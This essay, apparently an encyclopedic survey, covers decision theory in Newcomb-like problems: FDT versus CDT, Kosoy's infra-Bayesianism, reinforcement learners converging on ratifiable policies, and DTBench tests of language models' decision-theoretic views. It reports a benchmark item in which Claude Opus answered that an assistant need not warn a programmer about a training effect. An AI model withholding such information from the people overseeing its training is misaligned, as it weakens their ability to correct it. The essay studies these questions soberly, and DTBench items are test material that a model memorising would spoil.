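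He thinks that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. A CDT agent then has a causal reason to take one box. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and would care about the real person's money even if she were the simulation. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the million to be in the box, which is worth $500,000 to her, while the extra $1,000 is worth only $500. On this view, CDT gives sensible advice in both kinds of case, which leaves less for a new theory to correct. The argument needs the simulated person to care about the real one. If she doesn't, she is in the position of the selfish agent in Bomb.

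### Commitment or metaphysics

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* is by a writer who tried two ways out of this stalemate within two weeks in July 2026. The first was to stop calling the theory a decision theory. Everyone agrees that a person who expects blackmail should bind herself not to pay, if she can. She might go further and commit herself, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. She would then behave like an FDT agent without having to believe that refusing is rational once the threat has come. The writer called the study of what such a promise covers "commitment theory" and left the question of rational choice to the academics.

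This makes the advice in Bomb easier to understand. A person who takes Left is keeping a promise in the one case out of a trillion trillion where it kills her. Whether any human could keep it is a question for psychology. Unlike MacAskill's global CDT, the proposal also covers situations nobody foresaw, because the promise includes any commitment that would have been good to make.

The writer called it a tautology that such a promise is worth making, but a CDT agent free to choose the terms would add son-of-CDT's exception for predictions that somebody has already made. The writer replied that the exception hardly matters for humans, since nobody has predicted them well enough in advance. The exception may matter for an AI whose developers have kept copies of its earlier versions.

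The second post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, discusses the AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created, before it can promise anything. According to the post, FDT and an ordinary view of the world really conflict only in cases of this kind. Besides the claims about other branches of reality and abstract computations, the post describes a third that could give the AI a reason to refuse, namely that refusing might make its situation impossible, so that the blackmail never took place. The writer has some sympathy for all three claims, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on such ideas while saying that their theory needed no metaphysics. Dai commented that his first post on UDT had been open about its metaphysics, including the suggestion that all mathematical structures might exist.

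Some defenders of FDT answer that every decision theory makes an agent consider things that won't happen, since she compares acts she won't perform. The writer replies that a CDT agent only considers acts she could choose to perform, while an FDT agent has to suppose that what she sees in front of her isn't happening. Soares has gone some way towards accepting this. He said it would be a valid objection to call him "flat-out metaphysically wrong", but not to point out that he violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

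If that is the real disagreement, examples like Bomb can't resolve it, because each side already knows what the other will say about them. The unusual metaphysical claims also aren't needed when the predictor works by simulation. The agent may then be the simulation, so by Neal's argument even a CDT agent has a reason to take one box. The claims are needed for cruder predictors, which may be right only 60% of the time, but MacAskill doubts that FDT recommends taking one box in those cases at all.

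## How infra-Bayesianism handles Newcomb-like problems

Philosophers who argue about Newcomb's problem or Bomb usually assume that the agent already knows how the predictor works. Vanessa Kosoy starts from an agent that has to learn this from experience. She thinks causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) are too simple to serve as the standard of comparison, because both assume that the agent already understands its world in exactly the form the theory needs. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel and first published in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents in worlds they can't fully describe, such as a world that contains a predictor of the agent. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy said that the theory solves a very large class of the problems that people invented updateless decision theory (UDT) for, and that nobody had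 fully formalised UDT before. She argues that nobody should expect a learning agent to solve problems outside that class.

### Why an agent cannot describe its whole world

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible history of the world. As it observes more, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave its observations higher probability. Its predictions come to match what happens if the true hypothesis is on the list, but there is usually no such guarantee otherwise.

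Suppose the world consists of two bits, and a learner considers every combination possible except (1, 1). If it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. If the world is (1, 1), the learner is certain of something false and will act on it.

In a two-bit world, someone can add the missing hypothesis. A real agent can't do this, because it has to calculate with its hypotheses. Each hypothesis must therefore take less computation than the whole agent, but a world that contains the agent takes more computation than the agent does. Kosoy adds that nobody can give an agent a reliable forecast of its own behavior, since it might read the forecast and do the opposite.

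People often say more loosely that an agent can't contain a model of itself, because the model would have to contain another model, and so on forever. One forum commenter objected that this is false as stated, because a program can print its own source code, and an agent in a simple enough world could store a compressed description of everything in it. The argument from computation is harder to refute, because an agent can have a description of a predictor without knowing what the predictor will do. If the predictor works by running the whole agent, the agent can't run the predictor in turn.

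Kosoy's solution is to use hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. For example, she represents the hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0 by the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. The even-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce. A Bayesian who averaged over this set would get a single distribution, which would assign definite probabilities to the even bits, such as a 50% chance of 1 for each. Economists already used sets of distributions to represent uncertainty without probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel applied such sets to learning and then generalised them.

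The sets have to be convex, which means that a set containing two distributions also contains every mixture of them. For a single yes-or-no event, a convex set is just an interval of probabilities. The agent judges each policy by its worst case. It chooses the policy π that maximises

min E[ U | π, e ]

where U is utility and the minimum is over all environments e that the hypothesis allows. Suppose the agent thinks that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.6, and someone offers a $1 bet at even odds. Betting on rain has an expected value between −$0.10 and $0.20, and betting against it has an expected value between −$0.20 and $0.10. Both worst cases are negative, so the agent declines both bets. A Bayesian would take one of them unless her probability was exactly one half.

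An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, each of them a set. It averages across hypotheses with ordinary prior probabilities and takes the worst case only within each one. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, and the true world fits one of them, then in the long run it gets at least as much as that hypothesis guarantees. Planning for the best case would provide no such guarantee. But a useful hypothesis has to rule something out, because the agent's actions would hardly matter in the worst of all conceivable worlds.

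### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Under this rule, learning something can change which policy the agent prefers. Before a coin toss, the best policy may be a compromise that does reasonably well however the coin lands. If the agent sees the result and updates each distribution in the usual way, it stops considering the other outcome, and a different policy may then look best. Kosoy calls counterfactual mugging the perfect example of this problem.

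She and Appel therefore replaced probability distributions with affine measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write an affine measure as a pair

(λμ, b)

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant, and neither λ nor b is negative. If f gives the return from each history, the value of the pair is

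λ E_μ[ f ] + b

and the value of a whole set is the lowest value of any pair in it. Roughly, λ records how likely the agent was from the start to end up where it is now, and b records the expected utility of the branches where it did not end up.

Now suppose the agent observes an event L. Write L for the function that is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and g for the return from each history under the agent's policy. The update is

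(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The update first keeps only the histories that fit the observation. It then adds to the constant term b what the other histories would have contributed to expected value. For example, if a fair coin pays $8 on heads and the agent sees tails, half of the measure is left and b goes up by 0.5 × $8 = $4. Finally, the update rescales the whole set, which doesn't change which policy is best.

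A Bayesian update depends only on prior beliefs and the evidence. An infra-Bayesian update also depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done if it had seen different evidence, because both affect the constant term b. When there is only one affine measure, there is no worst case to take, so the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

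In standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, an environment responds to the agent's actions, not its policy, so no single environment of this kind can express the idea that Omega knows what the agent will do. One aim of Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* was to represent Newcomb-like problems using sets of these environments.

This is possible because the agent takes the worst case separately for each policy. Each environment contains a fixed prediction, but the worst environment depends on the policy. It is as if an adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, read the agent's policy and then picked the environment.

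Suppose the prizes in Newcomb's problem are $1 in box A and $100 in box B. The agent's hypothesis contains two environments, one for each prediction. Without further assumptions, taking only B earns nothing in the worst case, when Omega has wrongly left B empty, while taking both earns at least $1. The worst-case rule alone would therefore make the agent take both.

Kosoy and Appel's solution is the Nirvana trick. Under the hypothesis, the agent goes to an imaginary state of infinite utility whenever it acts contrary to Omega's prediction.

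| | Omega expects only B | Omega expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $100 | Nirvana | $100 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

A case with infinite utility is never the worst case, so the agent ignores both cases where the prediction is wrong. It compares $100 with $1 and takes only B.

If Omega really is a perfect predictor, the agent never contradicts a prediction, so it never sees anything that refutes this strange hypothesis. Kosoy said on AXRP that she introduced the Nirvana trick as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then found they could get the same result by allowing empty sets, which stand for impossible events. By convention, the lowest value in an empty set is infinite, so an agent that plans for the worst case treats an impossible event as if it were infinitely good.

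*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a post in a later series on the theory, takes a similar approach with probabilities that add up to less than one. The missing probability is the probability of a contradiction. The agent minimises losses, and a contradiction brings no loss, so a contradiction again counts as the best possible outcome.

The trick resembles the chicken rule from the $5 and $10 problem, since both make an action that should be impossible the most attractive one. Theorists add the chicken rule to the agent as an extra instruction, but in the later versions of infra-Bayesianism the same behavior follows from how the theory represents impossibility.

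In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent does what an EDT agent would do if it were certain that Omega never makes mistakes. The theories differ in XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent pays but an infra-Bayesian agent refuses, because agents that would refuse lose less on average.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The hypothesis again contains one environment for each prediction. If the agent acts against the prediction, the mistake is exposed when the coin lands tails, and the agent receives infinite utility. A 50% chance of infinite utility has infinite expected value, so the worst case again excludes the mistaken predictions.

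| | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays on tails | $4,950 | Nirvana | $4,950 |
| Agent refuses on tails | Nirvana | $0 | $0 |

So the agent plans to pay, and it still wants to after the coin lands tails. If Omega expected payment, the heads branch was worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, and the update has stored this amount in b. The tails branch has measure 0.5, so paying is worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If Omega expected refusal, b is zero and refusing is worth nothing. These values are the same as before the toss. A Bayesian who updated in the usual way would drop the $5,000 and refuse.

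A UDT agent makes the same choice, but in Dai's version it does so without updating its prior. An infra-Bayesian agent does update, and the b term keeps the update from changing its choice. It still needs a prior over its hypotheses, so the problem of choosing one remains. But Kosoy wants the agent to learn, which makes the prior matter less when a problem recurs. If the prior gives the right hypothesis some weight and the agent meets the problem many times, she expects its payoff to approach that of the best policy.

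The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what someone who becomes an infra-Bayesian at 40 should do. Kosoy hadn't considered this before, and her first thought was that the person should choose as if they had been an infra-Bayesian from birth, and treat what they had actually done until then as a constraint. Son-of-CDT, by contrast, ignores any prediction made before the change.

Kosoy also has a proposal for the version in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent would have access to a computer that can run any program, and treat the computer as part of its environment. It would then observe the digit's value, just as it would observe how a coin lands. In 2021 she thought this could handle the problem "in a rather elegant way".

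### When the agent can see into the box

The method fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega predicts what the agent would do if it saw that box B was full. The amounts are again $1 and $100. An agent that sees that B is empty should take both boxes and get the $1, so the policies worth comparing differ only in what the agent would do if it saw that B was full.

| | Omega expects only B | Omega expects both | Worst case |
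|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would take only B if it were full | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| Agent would take both if B were full | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

In the first row, Omega may wrongly expect the agent to take both boxes if it sees that B is full. Omega then leaves B empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1. Because the agent never sees a full box, it can't prove Omega wrong and doesn't reach Nirvana, so the mistaken prediction still counts towards the worst case. Both policies are worth $1, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that would get it $100 from an accurate predictor.

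The method does work if Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose Omega leaves B empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes when B is empty. If the agent would take only B in that case, Omega can act on a wrong prediction only by showing the agent an empty box, and the agent's choice then proves the prediction wrong. The best policy is to take only B if it is empty and both boxes if B is full. An accurate Omega then fills B, and the agent leaves with $101.

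Adding a little noise fixes the first version. Suppose that when Omega expects the agent to take both boxes, it still has a small probability ε of filling B. An agent that would take only B then has some chance of seeing a full box and proving Omega wrong. Proving Omega wrong gives infinite utility, so even a small chance of it means this case can't be the worst case. Taking only B is therefore worth $100, while taking both is worth $1 + ε × $100, or $2 if ε is 1%.

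The noise can also come from the agent. Learning systems often try random actions to explore, and Kosoy considered an agent that sometimes doesn't do what it intended. In the agent's model, Omega predicts the intention, and the contents of the box depend on the action after any random change. This works with a small loss in performance, but she found it "a little hacky" and knew of no deep justification for it. Another fix gives impossible events infinitely small probabilities, which makes the mathematics much more complicated.

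Noise helps less if utility has an upper limit, as it often does in learning theory. Nirvana is then only as good as the best ordinary outcome, so the agent needs a considerable chance of reaching it. Parfit's hitchhiker shows the difference. Suppose death is worth 0, survival with the money 0.5 and survival after paying 0.4, and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. N is the utility of Nirvana.

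- If the agent pays, it gets 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 with a driver who expected payment and 0.01 × N with one who expected refusal.
- If the agent refuses, it gets 0.99 × N with a driver who expected payment and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 with one who expected refusal.

When N is 100, the worst-case values are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, so the agent pays, and for the right reason. When N is 1, the values are 0.01 and 0.005. The agent still pays, but by a small margin, and the value for paying comes from the case where the driver misjudged it. The same kind of reasoning can lead to the wrong choice in a slightly different problem.

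Repeating the problem can make up for this. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* considers the noisy transparent problem with losses between 0 and 1. The two best policies tie if the agent faces the problem only once. If the agent faces it n times, the chance that a false prediction survives every round is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, that chance is about 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. With enough rounds, the agent prefers to take only B when it is full.

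### Pseudocausality

Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. Informally, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Noise makes the transparent problem pseudocausal because it gives the full box some chance of appearing under every policy.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy that never leads to behavior different from what π* prescribes is also optimal. The transparent problem without noise is not pseudocausal. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty box B, and π* also prescribes taking both when box B is empty. The agent's behavior therefore never differs from what π* prescribes, but it gets $1, while an agent that follows π* gets $100.

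The post also states a theorem about pseudocausal problems that the agent meets repeatedly. As the agent gives more weight to the future, the lowest loss it can guarantee approaches the lowest loss possible in the problem. Any family of policies that is optimal for the agent's model in this limit is also optimal for the real problem.

Pseudocausality does not exclude Bomb, because the predictor is very occasionally wrong and even someone who would take Left has a tiny chance of finding a bomb there. An infra-Bayesian agent that accepted the description of the problem would take Left, as an FDT agent would, so MacAskill's objection applies to both.

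In 2025 Kosoy presented a general framework for comparing decision theories and used FDT as its standard of correct choice. FDT needs logical counterfactuals, which nobody knows how to define in general. Her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, needs only a set of possibilities for how the agent might behave and what might happen. To evaluate a policy, the agent removes the possibilities in which it doesn't follow that policy and assigns them zero loss. Kosoy proved that if a pseudocausal problem repeats often enough, this procedure selects the same policy as FDT.

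In one of her examples, Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. If a CDT or EDT agent thinks it is equally likely to press each button, it values A at a third of $4, or $1.33, so it presses C. The best policy is to press A whatever the coin shows. The problem is pseudocausal, so an infra-Bayesian agent that faces it often enough will earn the $4.

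Oddly, adding the same constant to every loss can change an infra-Bayesian agent's choice, even though the problem is otherwise the same. This doesn't happen with FDT, CDT or EDT. It happens here because a contradiction always counts as a loss of zero, so a higher constant makes contradictions more attractive. Kosoy thought this might be an unavoidable result of learning but had no argument ready. She has a version that isn't affected by the constant, but she thinks it is incompatible with learning, because a tiny change in a probability can completely change the recommended choice.

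### Why a learner might need this limit

Kosoy once treated the transparent problem as something to repair, but she later leaned towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to solve it without noise. She argues that if a hypothesis implies the agent will never see a full box, and the agent then sees one, it should drop that hypothesis and rely on its other hypotheses. An agent following UDT would instead keep to the policy that was best according to the hypothesis it has just seen falsified. Kosoy calls this being "too updateless".

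The argument affects which problems count as fair tests of a decision theory. Theorists need a rule for this because anyone can invent a problem in which Omega punishes followers of a particular theory. Yudkowsky proposed that the outcome should depend only on what agents do, not on how they decide. Kosoy would also require pseudocausality, because without it an agent can't learn how to do well. She accepts that in problems that aren't pseudocausal, her agents may regret not having bound themselves in advance. She left open the possibility of a weaker condition that would still permit learning.

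Kosoy's argument is convincing for an agent that is unsure what problem it faces, as any agent in the real world is. It is less convincing as an answer to the original puzzle, which asks what someone should do if she knows the rules for certain. Kosoy in effect replies that nobody ever knows the rules for certain.

She later corrected part of this after her spouse, Marcus, pointed out a mistake. The argument is about infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, but she had also applied it to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory that covers how an agent should reason about a physical world it is part of. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses this extension. According to the correction, a physicalist agent that repeatedly faces the transparent problem would take only box B, even without noise, so pseudocausality is not quite the right condition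 for infra-Bayesian physicalism.

The physicalist agent still differs from a UDT agent in more complicated cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard someone who presses B as "not really me" and so as unpredictable, in which case it may take both boxes.

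In another example, the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do after seeing a green light, but the light is always red. A UDT agent would take one box if it ever saw green. A physicalist agent that saw green would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong and might take both boxes. So the argument about surprise still applies to physicalist agents, though to fewer problems than Kosoy first thought.

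### Whether the trick assumes its own answer

Chris Leong, who also writes about decision theory on the forums, objected that the Nirvana trick contributes nothing to solving Newcomb's problem. He argued that a theorist who assigns infinite utility to mistaken predictions so that the agent ignores them could just as well exclude them by hand. Leong thought the use of infinity created a false impression that the agent had made a real decision, and he would have been more impressed if the infinite utility had arisen naturally. He thought the transparent version of the problem confirmed his objection, because there too the trick produces only the result the theorist built into it.

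Kosoy replied that later versions of the theory don't need the trick, since the agent's model can contain no next state after a contradiction. But she considered this a detail. Newcomb-like problems matter to her because they show where standard theories of agency fail, and she thinks people should test reinforcement learning as the standard theory. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated Newcomb-like games, although it succeeds in Newcomb's original problem. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward if the game is pseudocausal.

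Leong accepted that CDT and EDT ignore learning and called this an insight from Kosoy's work, but still expected a good learner to solve the transparent problem too. Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible.

Leong's objection is right for a single problem already described to the agent. Whoever writes the hypothesis assumes that Omega doesn't make mistakes, and the agent's choice follows by calculation. The empty-set version is tidier but starts from the same assumption. Kosoy replies that a learner has many hypotheses and finds out from experience which of them hold. If Kosoy is right, the theory contributes a kind of hypothesis that a learner can hold about its predictor without being able to simulate that predictor.

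Kosoy also had to explain why infra-Bayesian learning is better than trial and error, in which an agent treats each policy as a separate option, tries them all many times and keeps the best. She said a good learner should use regularities in the world to learn faster. She expects the number of trials an infra-Bayesian learner needs to depend on how complicated the problem really is, and normally to be far smaller than trial and error requires.

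### Regret bounds and a first implementation

Her reply therefore depends on whether anyone can build such learners. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it would have got from the best policy. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whereas it stays constant if regret grows in proportion to them.

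In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had regret bounds only for some toy settings. By the time she answered Leong, Kosoy could cite algorithms with reasonably good bounds for bandit problems, which are simple repeated choices. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that includes the post on Newcombian problems, also covers known bounds for a type of decision process in which the agent sees the current state but has only a set of possible probabilities for what comes next.

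Counterfactual mugging needs a harder type of model, in which part of the state is hidden. Kosoy told Leong that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good bound for such models, though she thought one very likely exists. The pseudocausality theorem does apply to counterfactual mugging, but only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how many rounds an agent needs.

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. One test was a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The program took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below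 it, and earned the best possible average.

However, Aryal and colleagues had given the program all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They note that "there is nothing to be learned" in this test, and the program didn't update its beliefs as it played. For each policy, it calculated how the predictor would respond and what the agent would earn. Leong's objection fully applies to this result. An EDT agent with the same information would also take one box whenever α was above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they say that EDT gets the right answer for a different reason.

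Their other main tests were bandit problems, which have no predictor. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machine arms whose chances of paying out may change every round. It knows only that the first arm's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always chooses the second arm. It loses at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

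Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single corner of the possible range. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second arm even if the first keeps giving higher rewards. This makes sense if an adversary controls the machine, but otherwise the agent gives up reward for no benefit.

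Another test did involve some learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign any probability to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

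| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian's. An agent loses that much by choosing the worse arm 99 times, at 0.4 each time. So the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids that arm in case it is trapped.

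Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret is still linear: it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their program handles only small problems with a few hypotheses and no sequence of states, but they had begun work on longer decision problems. No agent in these tests had to discover from its own rewards that something was predicting it.

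## Newcomb-like problems in learning agents and language models

Kosoy and Appel designed a new kind of learner for worlds that contain predictors. Companies train their AI systems by more ordinary methods, which assume that the world reacts to what an agent does and not to how it chooses. Researchers have therefore asked what ordinary systems do in Newcomb-like problems. They have proved theorems about simple learners and studied language models with test questions and experiments. Some of them had worked on the older theory, but they mostly ask what a system will do, whereas MIRI's theorists asked what an ideal agent should do.

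### Where a reward learner can settle

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studied value-based reinforcement learning. A value-based learner estimates the reward it can expect from each action. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries the others, and corrects its estimates as rewards come in. In the paper, the learner's rewards depend on both its actions and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action.

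One practical example is a self-driving car that is tested by driving carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so careful driving looks good in the trial. Once everyone knows that cars of this type are always careful, drivers cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

The main result uses ratifiability, an idea from academic philosophy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy and the world responds to it. An agent that knows it follows such a policy has no reason to wish it had acted differently. Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy at all, that policy must be ratifiable. They assumed that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest.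 The result holds because if some other action did better under the policy, the learner would discover this by exploring and would move away from the policy.

Newcomb's problem shows how this can cost reward. In their version, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes only the opaque box, but not what it will do this time. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the other box always adds 5. Taking one box is therefore worth 10p, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The average reward is

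p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one under any policy, so the agent learns to take both more often. Each step in that direction lowers the value of both actions. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5, half of what the agent would get by always taking one. The agent never learns that always taking one box earns more, because it compares actions under its current policy rather than comparing policies.

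A learner that stops exploring is slightly less constrained, because it only has to settle on a policy whose actions are all equally good. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. Such a learner could keep taking one box because it no longer tries taking both.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that unmodified learning algorithms reach the solution with the highest expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box. Whether a learner does so depends on what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues point out that the problem becomes an ordinary one if the predictor foresees the actual choice with a fixed accuracy r. With the same prizes, a learner will then learn to prefer one box when r is above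 0.75. Demski had described the same dependence in his 2021 exchange with Open Philanthropy. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, since someone who has a program's code may know the probability of each choice without knowing how the program's random numbers will come out.

The theorem also covers symmetric games between an agent and an opponent with the same policy. The ratifiable policies are then exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect. Copies may settle on a poor outcome even when they have no conflict of interest. Suppose both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, so a learner can get stuck with half the available reward.

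Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't mix evenly, so the city it usually chooses keeps changing. Another common type chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value, and it can reach the even mixture if it reduces its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even this type drifts away from the only ratifiable policy. They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the learner, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The learners that nearly always take the highest-valued action moved from one usual action to another in longer and longer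 cycles.

In 2017 Dewey had looked without success for a case in which a theory of rational choice predicts how a real learning system will fail, and this work comes close to providing one. Nobody programmed these learners to follow causal decision theory (CDT), yet they end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The systems are very simple, however, and the useful concept came from philosophers who debated CDT, not from UDT or FDT. The project is connected to the older research mainly through people. It began at an AI safety camp in 2018, and Linda Linsefors had taken part in the Facebook discussion of son-of-CDT that year.

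Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid this problem by estimating the reward of whole policies, though nobody knew how practical that would be. Aryal and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to study infra-Bayesian learners. A different difficulty arises if an overseer rewards the agent by judging its actions. Oesterheld (2019) showed that two decision theories are then involved, the one the agent uses to maximise its reward and the one the overseer uses to evaluate its actions. Which of them describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

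### Skill and attitude in language models

Language models can discuss decision theory, so researchers can ask them about it directly. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, and four colleagues presented a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, the dataset (now called DTBench) has 537 questions. Of these, 407 test skill, typically by asking what a certain theory recommends in a given scenario. A second expert checked the answers to these questions, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example whether to take one box. These have no correct answer, so the benchmark records only whether a reply agrees with evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT, both or neither.

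Without this separation, a model that takes both boxes might be a convinced follower of CDT or might have misunderstood the story.

The most discussed finding is that more capable models give answers more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld's team with discovering this and reports that Anthropic found the same when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment, alongside tests of honesty and reckless behaviour. The benchmark's developers say the trend appeared in that evaluation too.

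Perhaps all models lean towards EDT, and only the more capable ones can work out what it recommends. The developers tested this by comparing skill and attitude questions about the same story. A model's general skill still predicted its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that story.

In 2026 they found a correlation of 0.8 between skill and attitude across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. But the attitudes of Anthropic's main models correlate just as strongly with their release dates. The correlations therefore don't show whether the attitudes changed because of skill or because of something else that differed between models, such as their training text. Newer models may have been trained on more text from LessWrong or influenced by it. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, taking one box was about nine times as popular as taking both.

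It is also unclear which theory the models are moving towards. EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly every question in the set, except in a few cases such as XOR Blackmail and counterfactual mugging. Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's developers, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper left out 16 that mix in other issues. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends. Opus answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer but may not reflect any support for CDT. Of the remaining 17 disagreements, only two were on cases that separate updateless theories from ordinary EDT, while 13 were on questions where Cooper thought EDT and FDT agree, which suggests that Opus usually departed from both theories.

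The models' own statements point more clearly to FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check from 2026, all the models took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion. Those are FDT's answers, although many defenders of EDT would also smoke. In another informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked without further guidance, but one box when told to disregard the majority view among philosophers. A model's stated view can therefore depend on whose opinion it gives weight to, and a preference for FDT by name may partly reflect how often people recommend it online.

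### Training a model against its copies

Bell and colleagues' theorem covers value-based learners, but developers usually train language models with a different method, which makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The Kimi experiment shows that this method can push a model in the same direction.

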